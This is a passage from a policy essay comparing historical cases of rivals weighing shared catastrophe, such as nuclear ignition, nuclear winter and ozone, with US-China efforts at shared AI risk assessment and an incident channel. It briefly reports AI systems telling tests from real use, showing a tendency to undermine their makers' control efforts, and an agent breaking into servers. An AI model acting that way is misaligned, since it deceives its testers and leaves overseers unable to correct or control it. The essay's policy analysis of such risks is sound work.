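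In 1951 Teller had another group redo the calculation of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the reactions and found fusion less likely than the 1946 report had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the measurements mattered. Bethe's public statements also became firmer. Soon after the war he told senators that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", as Time reported, and he called it impossible only later.

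A few scientists decided that the risk was acceptable. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* that he found no evidence that they raised the question with civilian leaders. In Germany, the question reached Hitler. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted". But Nautilus attributes Germany's decision not to pursue a bomb to its scientists' doubts that they could finish one in time to affect the war.

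The two sides never compared their answers, so the case can't show whether one would have trusted the other's. It does show that people in a race will sometimes stop to check for a shared catastrophe. Physics could settle the question because the danger came down to a ratio, and nobody has a comparable ratio for superintelligence. The race also continued after its original justification was gone, since the first test came two months after Germany surrendered.

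### Did Soviet leaders think they could win a nuclear war?

By the 1970s Americans knew that nuclear war would be terrible, but they argued about whether Soviet leaders accepted that it would ruin them too. In 1976 the Harvard historian Richard Pipes led a panel of outside experts, appointed by the CIA's director, which concluded that the Soviet Union was preparing to fight and win such a war. He argued this publicly the next year in the magazine *Commentary*. The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported him as saying that most of President Carter's officials wrongly believed in mutual destruction, and that the Soviets would be ahead in almost every kind of nuclear weapon by 1981 or 1982.

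In the terms of the race models, Pipes argued that the rival saw catastrophe as bearable and would continue even if the United States held back.

His evidence came largely from Soviet military writing. The Hoover Institution notes that most of it was secret and that few American researchers had the Russian or the inclination to work through it. It adds that Moscow worked hard from the late 1960s to convince Americans that it shared their way of thinking. This made Soviet reassurances hard to rely on, since a government that hoped to win a nuclear war might have offered them too. Time's *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions* recounts that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, called nuclear war "unwinnable" and "madness" and promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first.

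Pipes's critics replied that armies plan to win wars regardless of what their political leaders expect. The CIA's *Contrasts in American and Soviet Strategic Thought* gives a version of this point that fits both sides' evidence. In its account, Soviet planners wanted their country to survive and defeat its main enemy if deterrence failed, and thought that preparing to do so would help prevent a war.

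The American government moved towards Pipes's view. A member of the 1976 panel told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that the Carter administration first rejected the panel's findings, but that a second panel, set up by the national security adviser, reached similar ones. In 1980 Carter signed a directive, PD-59, that called for forces able to deny the Soviet Union anything it could regard as victory. So a belief about what Soviet leaders believed shifted American plans towards more preparation for war.

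Meanwhile Moscow feared an American attack. From 1981 the main objective of the KGB, the Soviet security service, was to detect preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a speech by its chief quoted in History News Network's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare*. Each side could read the other's precautions as a plan to strike first.

Better evidence about Soviet thinking came too late to help, when a Pentagon contractor interviewed former Soviet officials as the Soviet Union was collapsing. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) describes their accounts of a 1972 exercise, in which officers told Brezhnev that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 per cent of the country's industry. A general who was there said that Brezhnev "trembled" when asked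 to press a button and wanted to know whether it was definitely an exercise. According to History News Network, the study found that American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness and understated Moscow's fear of a first strike. Hines (1995), in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, compared such testimony with the American intelligence estimates of the time.

Retired officials may remember themselves as more sensible than they were. Still, Pipes was probably right about what the Soviet armed forces prepared for but wrong about what Soviet political leaders expected.

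In November 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared in Geneva that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan had used almost the same words since 1982. He wrote in his memoirs that he had been surprised to learn how many Soviet leaders were truly afraid of the United States. The declaration contained no new evidence and required neither man to give anything up, but it made what each had said separately common knowledge. The two countries gave up more in 1987, when they agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles and let each other's inspectors watch.

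Persuasion was probably not the only cause, because the Soviet Union had also changed leaders. Pipes himself was not won over about Soviet aims. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Pipes, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting), he still described a Soviet Union striving for "global hegemony".

Washington and Moscow disagreed about each other's beliefs, but both had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima. AI developers are worse placed in one respect, because they also disagree about the danger itself.

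### Nuclear winter

In 1983 five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published a warning that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and freeze the continents. In the strongest version of the idea, described in a passage published by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW, smoke stays in the stratosphere for a decade or more, ruining harvests and starving nearly everyone within a year or two.

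If that was right, even an attacker that destroyed every enemy missile would starve. Striking first would be worse than holding back whether or not the rival could retaliate, which ought to bring a dangerous standoff closer to harmony.

Soviet and American scientists quickly took up the idea of nuclear winter. Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov in Moscow ran their own climate model and also found severe cooling, and researchers from both countries discussed their results by satellite link in front of an audience. But the Moscow model was adapted from an American one, so its similar result was weaker evidence than it seemed.

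The dispute over nuclear winter was mainly among Americans. The 1983 team had used a model of a planet without oceans or seasons. In 1986 Stanley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a model that included both and found much milder cooling, which people came to call nuclear autumn. The amount of cooling also depended heavily on how much smoke the fires would produce. The US Defense Nuclear Agency paid for research on that question, including *Nuclear Winter Source-Term Studies*, one volume of which deals with the vegetation that explosions would ignite around missile silos. In 1985 an international review by some 300 scientists had concluded that hunger after a nuclear war might kill more people than the bombs.

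Sagan had proposed cutting arsenals below a danger point, which he put very roughly at 500 to 2,000 strategic warheads. The two superpowers had many times that number. The Magdeburg experiments suggest why this threshold was a poor basis for a bargain. Sagan's range was proportionally wider than the one that broke cooperation in the experiments.

How much nuclear winter research influenced governments is disputed. The Pentagon told Congress in 1985 that nuclear winter was possible but was no reason to change strategy, and argued that it strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defence. Lawrence Badash's history *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* finds little influence on American policy. Those who think the theory had more influence point to Moscow, where the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, who promoted the Soviet research, advised Gorbachev. Gorbachev said in 2000 that knowing about nuclear winter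 had been a great stimulus to him.

That is one man's recollection fifteen years later, and he had other reasons to want fewer weapons, including a failing economy. In 1986 he had called the Chernobyl explosion another warning of what the nuclear age could bring. The more sceptical view seems right for Washington, because its planners already expected retaliation to be ruinous, and a theory that made a nuclear war look worse gave them little new reason to avoid one. In Tan's model of the AI race, greater danger also adds little incentive for caution, though for a different reason.

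### The ozone layer

Of these cases, rivals' beliefs and behaviour both changed most over the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. European governments, whose companies exported large amounts of CFCs, preferred a cap on production capacity that would have cost those companies little.

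The Europeans distrusted American warnings. Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, recalled suspicions that American companies had substitutes ready and wanted a treaty to create a market for them. At first each side also relied on its own national reports, so it could pick the one that suited it.

In 1985 the World Meteorological Organization, NASA and other bodies organised a joint assessment that replaced the competing reports on ozone. About 150 scientists from 11 countries took part. The same year, British researchers in Antarctica reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third, and NASA then found the same loss in its satellite records.

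In September 1987, governments agreed in Montreal to halve CFC production by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet shown what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and the negotiators deliberately left it out of their reasoning. The events after the agreement are a better test of whether evidence mattered. Early in March 1988, the chief executive of DuPont, the largest CFC producer, told senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, a panel of more than a hundred scientists reported that ozone was falling over the northern hemisphere as well, and within days DuPont said it would stop making CFCs. Governments agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved their deadline to 1996.

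A rival explanation for the Montreal Protocol is that it was cheap. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion over many decades and bring benefits of over $3.5 trillion, mostly from avoided cancer deaths. It put the benefits at over $1.3 trillion even if the United States cut CFCs alone. By those estimates, cutting CFCs was the best choice for the United States whatever other countries did. The economist Scott Barrett and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein both emphasize this.

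Low cost can't be the whole explanation, because the benefits in that calculation came from the science. A government that thought the ozone layer was safe would have seen only the $21 billion cost. Good substitutes weren't ready either. DuPont had cut back its search for them around 1980, when regulation seemed less likely, and resumed it when the threat of regulation returned, so the treaty helped to make restraint cheap. DuPont also changed its mind after the treaty had bound its competitors, which made stopping much less of a sacrifice.

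Two other provisions gave countries more reason to join. Members could not trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so each new member made staying out less attractive. In 1990 members also agreed to create a fund to cover poorer countries' costs of complying, and China and India joined soon afterwards.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Could rivals check the evidence? | Cost of restraint | What changed |
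|---|---|---|---|
| Burning the atmosphere | No, the work was secret | Giving up the bomb | Nothing, since the danger wasn't real |
| Soviet views of nuclear war | Hardly, until after the Cold War | Giving up weapons that each side thought it needed | A joint statement in 1985 and a verified treaty in 1987 |
| Nuclear winter | Partly, through shared models | Very large cuts in arsenals | Perhaps some influence in Moscow |
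| Ozone | Yes, with their own instruments | Small, and falling | Rich countries stopped making CFCs |

The harm would have reached all sides in every case, so it can't explain why the cases turned out differently. Shared harm may be necessary, but it was not enough. The other two conditions were evidence that both sides could check and restraint that required giving up little. Both were met most fully for ozone, so the cases don't show which mattered more.

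Frontier AI would be harder to give up than CFCs were. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's sales, while frontier AI is nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic, and some governments expect it to determine which country is most powerful. The closest equivalent to a CFC substitute would be a much safer way of building AI that was almost as profitable. A slowdown would also require giving up less than a pause, as RAND's model suggests, though it would remove less of the danger.

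In the evidence available to rivals, AI falls somewhere between ozone and the Soviet case. Rivals could run the same tests on their own models, as the British and Americans took their own ozone measurements, and the bodies that now assess AI risk could serve the role of the 1985 ozone assessment. But much of the relevant behaviour happens inside companies that keep their best systems private. The ozone layer also thinned measurably for years while there was still time to act, and nobody knows whether AI would give such a long and measurable warning before people lost control of it.

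Four cases are very weak support for any general rule. These were chosen because they are well known, and a different selection could look much worse. For example, the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, even though the effects of such weapons could spread back to the country that used them. The record is also biased towards lucky outcomes, because if rivals had ever misjudged a danger that killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it.

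## Shared assessments of AI risk now in use

Several bodies now produce joint assessments of AI risk, as scientists did for the ozone layer in 1985, but none has the support of both the US and Chinese governments.

### What an assessment has to change

Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries will have reason to accelerate until they can coordinate on the basis of "a common knowledge of the global risks". Their model doesn't prove this, because both countries in it see the same danger from the start. The claim is about what real rivals would need in order to resemble those countries.

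An assessment has to raise each side's estimate of p above the threshold for an assurance game and show each side that the other's estimate has risen.

Suppose two governments with the running example's payoffs both put p at 5 per cent, and a joint assessment persuades each that it is 12 per cent. Each would now hold back if the other did. Compared with racing, holding back leaves a government 3.2 better off if the rival also holds back and 6.2 worse off if the rival races, so it needs to be 66 per cent confident that the rival will hold back. Both governments, though persuaded, go on racing if each thinks there is only a 60 per cent chance that the assessment persuaded the other.

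If the assessment had put the risk at 20 per cent, the same doubts would not have stopped them. Both governments could also reduce those doubts by publicly endorsing the finding.

### Reports for governments

The International AI Safety Report is the closest equivalent to the ozone assessment. At a 2023 summit in Britain, governments agreed to commission it, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, chairs it. About 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, each nominate an adviser. The advisers comment on drafts, but independent writers decide what goes in. The writers review published research and don't recommend policies. Where experts disagree, they describe the disagreement without resolving it.

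The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report (January 2025) found broad agreement that existing systems weren't capable enough to pose a risk of loss of control. Experts disagreed about the next several years. Some thought loss of control was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it deserved attention because the harm would be so great. The second edition (February 2026) made the same judgement about existing systems, but added that they were improving at relevant skills, such as working on their own, and could more often tell a test from real use. It came out five months before the attack on Hugging Face, which is the evidence most likely to change that judgement.

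TIME reported that the United States, which had supported the first edition, declined to back the second, while China supported it.

The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, and no more than two may share a nationality. Two are American and two are Chinese. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, objecting that the panel went beyond the UN's role.

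The panel must summarise the evidence every year without prescribing policy. Its first summary was meant for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva on 6 July, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), so the members had less than five months to prepare it. Their mandate covers only non-military matters, which leaves out the military advantage that makes states so afraid of losing the race.

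### Scientists' statements and joint tests

Some scientists have reached agreements without waiting for governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Chinese and Western researchers, including Bengio, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. In Shanghai in July 2025, they warned that some systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' efforts to control them.

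A red line, like the capability thresholds that OpenAI proposed, would help only if both sides could tell when a system had crossed it and believed that crossing it was dangerous.

The Singapore Consensus, which more than 100 researchers from 11 countries produced in 2025, is less ambitious. It lists research that rival companies and countries would all gain from sharing, on building trustworthy systems, measuring their risks and keeping control of them after release. Even a developer in a deadlock might want the results, so the consensus is easy to sign, and a signature is weak evidence of how worried the signer is. Neither the red lines nor the consensus gives a probability of catastrophe.

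Joint testing could produce evidence that rivals don't have to take on trust. In November 2024, the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore and five other countries formed a network of national AI safety institutes. Its members, which don't include China, have run the same tests on the same models in several languages, partly to learn why different laboratories get different results.

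American officials have nevertheless tested Chinese models, many of which anyone can download. In September 2025, the US government's testing centre announced that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek performed worse than American ones and were easier to hijack. Such a test may make an American official more afraid of Chinese AI but not of American AI. As in the earlier example of the two developers, a player has more reason to race if it thinks its rival's system is the more dangerous one. A test helps only if it shows both sides something worrying about their own systems.

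Of the two governments, only China supports the scientific report and voted for the UN panel, and only the United States belongs to the testing network. They also hold a bilateral dialogue, but no scientific body advises it.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. The Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that they chose differently because China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the United States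 saw them as a way to manage particular risks. A technical assessment is unlikely to change many minds in such talks when only one side has sent people who can judge it.

Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks lapsed when the American administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

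Interest revived in April 2026, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model raised concern in Washington and Beijing. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to new talks in Beijing the following month. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became the dialogue's main American spokesman. In The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he doubts that there would be any talks if China were ahead, and says that the United States will put its own practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world". In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026).

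Shortly before Xi visited Washington in September, American officials proposed a channel for the two countries to tell each other about AI incidents. War on the Rocks (2026), a website on defence policy, quotes both governments' accounts of the summit that followed. In China's account, the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI", jointly prevent its misuse and keep it under human control. Washington was more specific, announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" (Trump's preferred name for AI) that would meet by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel.

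In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

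Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), an account by China's state news agency, Xinhua, has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The sentence does not mention testing, the incident channel or weapons.

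The next day, Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as calling this "very important". But VOA found that no written statement released after the talks included it. In the same week, the leaders of China, Russia and the United States did reaffirm in writing the words of Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 declaration on nuclear war, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

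Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details.

| Subject | Washington's account | Beijing's account of Shenzhen | What remained open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The two sides expect to share best practices | Nothing | Whether either would see the other's models or results |
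| Incidents | A direct channel for serious ones | Nothing | Which incidents count, and whether the channel works |
| Human control in general | Human judgement stays in command | AI always stays under human control | What control requires of a developer |
| Military decisions | No major operation without a person involved | Nothing | A written text, and any way to check |
| Pace of development | "Joint guardrails" | Coordination against safety risks | Any limit at all |

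The agreement on military decisions doesn't affect the race. Bessent said that it had "nothing to do with competition". A government could require a person to approve every air strike and still build superintelligence as fast as possible. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how even this limited commitment would work.

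### What an incident channel could teach

The channel's purpose is similar to that of the hotline the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, so that each could find out quickly whether an alarming act by the other was intentional. War on the Rocks classes the AI channel with such "confidence-building measures", which are voluntary and have no inspections or penalties. These measures can last a long time. The hotline led in 1987 to permanent centres for reducing nuclear risk, and in 2016 President Obama used the system to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. Such measures are also easy to abandon, and in 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement.

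AI could cause the kind of misunderstanding that hotlines are meant to clear up. War on the Rocks reports that during this year's American operation against Iran, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly started a war between the United States and China. If an AI agent hacked a foreign hospital by mistake, that could also look like an attack by a state.

A US-China incident channel would need to carry very few messages if it were meant only to prevent wars, but many more if it were meant to teach both sides how hard alignment is. The experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagree about which incidents would trigger its use. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two sides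 to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face would probably count under Triolo's rule, but perhaps not under Chan's, since it hurt nobody and did little damage.

In the earlier example of the worried developer, a second incident cut the confidence the developer needed in its rival's restraint from 70 to 30 per cent. Under the lower bar, a government that had already had an incident at home could learn of an independent one in its rival's country, which would have the same effect.

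A lack of reports on the channel would be much weaker evidence. In that example, a period without incidents halves the odds that alignment is hard. But if the rival reports only one incident in ten, a period without a report lowers the odds by just 4 per cent. Governments also can't report what companies don't tell them. Triolo says that both countries would first need to require their main AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other and assign technical staff to the job.

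### Wording that hides the number

Scientists who write by consensus tend to choose words that everyone can accept, and those words may cover probabilities that lead to different strategic games. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, ties its words to ranges of probability, with "very unlikely" meaning 0 to 10 per cent. Applied to an AI catastrophe, that range would include probabilities that produce a deadlock, a prisoner's dilemma and, at the upper end, an assurance game. The International AI Safety Report describes views on loss of control as ranging from implausible to likely, which lets each government keep its previous estimate.

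A cautious panel has an advantage, though, because its rare warnings are strong evidence. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50 per cent if alignment is hard and zero if it is easy, and a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is hard, so p is 5 per cent. A panel that needs unanimity might have a 40 per cent chance of issuing a warning if alignment is hard and a 4 per cent chance if it is easy. A warning would then raise p to 26 per cent, but the absence of one would lower it only to about 3 per cent, so ministers would be wrong to treat a mild consensus text as an all-clear.

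A panel could avoid much of the problem by publishing its members' individual estimates, with the range, next to the agreed text. It could also estimate how much danger going faster adds, which is the figure that matters when deciding whether to slow down.

### Experts chosen by someone else

A government can also ignore experts it didn't choose. In an earlier example, a warning from a trusted independent body raised an unworried developer's p from 5 to 17 per cent. Suppose a government starts from the same beliefs but thinks there is an even chance that its rival controls the panel, and that a controlled panel would issue the warning nine times in ten whether or not it was true. The government's p then rises only to 7.7 per cent, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. It becomes an assurance game only if the government puts the chance that its rival controls the panel below about 36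 per cent.

Letting each government nominate some of the experts reduces that suspicion, as does evidence that anyone can reproduce. But competing institutions are growing. In July 2026, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which soon had 37 members, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group of 26 signatories that aims to reduce dependence on China for AI supplies. If each side also had its own scientific reports, governments could pick the report that suited them, as they could on ozone before 1985.

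Smaller countries may be better hosts for a common assessment. Singapore belongs to the American-led supply group, has kept up AI cooperation with China, and hosted the scientists who wrote the 2025 consensus. Australia also signed the group's latest declaration, and days later it agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety.

### Learning about the rival's strength

Talks about danger also reveal capability, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, rivals who know how close they are may take more risks. Some supporters of the dialogue value it for what it reveals. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, told an audience in July that talking gives the United States "visibility into where China is going" and lets it understand, and perhaps exploit, Chinese vulnerabilities. Chow reported her remarks in a Hong Kong newspaper, so Chinese officials can read them too.

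The objection is weaker for some subjects than for others. Methods for detecting that a model is deceiving its testers reveal little about how far ahead a country is, while detailed results from its best unreleased model reveal a great deal. A full incident report does too, because an account of how an agent broke into a server shows what the agent can do. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Countries could leave the system's technique out of their notices and report only how control failed, but vaguer notices would be harder to believe.

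Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thinks the state of the competition limits any deal, because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to think it can catch up. Evidence that alignment is hard might make both countries want to stop, while evidence that the gap is small could make both hurry. The same document may contain both kinds of evidence.

### Agreement on the danger without inspections

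Even if all these problems disappeared, and both governments knew that p was 12 per cent and that the other knew it, each would still need to be 66 per cent confident that the other had really stopped. An assessment could show that stopping would be in the rival's interest, but not that the rival had no hidden project or that no faction in its government valued winning far more.

There are at least two reasons to expect little help from formal arms control. AI is hard to inspect because it has so many civilian uses, and, according to War on the Rocks, its military value is so uncertain that great powers won't want to accept limits. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

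A shared assessment can still make inspections easier to accept, because the higher the agreed p, the less reliable inspections need to be. If both sides put p at 20 per cent, data centre monitoring might be enough even if it missed a lot.

### How to tell whether a government's belief has moved

In September Trump called fear of AI a "hoax". At a news conference on 20 November he said of superintelligence, "Problem is, it may be too super", which is some evidence that his estimate of the risk rose. But Global Times, citing CBS News, reports that he also said "Whoever wins SI wins" at the news conference, and during the APEC summit he had called the technology "almost completely good". KJZZ notes that he was under pressure over technology outages at home, which gave him a reason to promise guardrails whatever he thought of the long-term danger.

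Beijing's position is equally unclear. Before the September summit, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told ThePrint that Chinese officials doubted whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. They may think advanced AI is very dangerous in general, which would make China more willing to restrain its own companies, or they may see a high danger only from American companies, which would not.

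Statements such as those in the table are weak evidence of worry because an unworried government would sign them almost as readily as a worried one. Suppose China thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that American leaders are seriously worried, and that 90 per cent of worried leaders would endorse human control, compared with 80 per cent of unworried ones. An endorsement would raise China's estimate only to 33 per cent. Now suppose the United States reports a serious incident that China could not have discovered, which 50 per cent of worried leaders would do but only 5 per cent of unworried ones. China's estimate would rise to 81 per cent. If worried leaders hold back when they expect their rival to do the same, then at a p of 12 per cent, an estimate of 81 per cent is high enough for restraint but 33 per cent is not.

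Other sacrifices would be informative in the same way. A government could let foreign experts test its most capable unreleased model, or require its own companies to report incidents and then fine one that didn't. Washington could offer to relax chip controls in return for inspections, giving up part of its lead. Instead, it tightened those controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Either government could also publish its estimate of p before and after an assessment, so that others could see how much the estimate changed.

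Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. A written definition of a reportable incident would show that the channel had gone beyond an announcement. A government's first report of something embarrassing to itself would be much better evidence of what that government believed.
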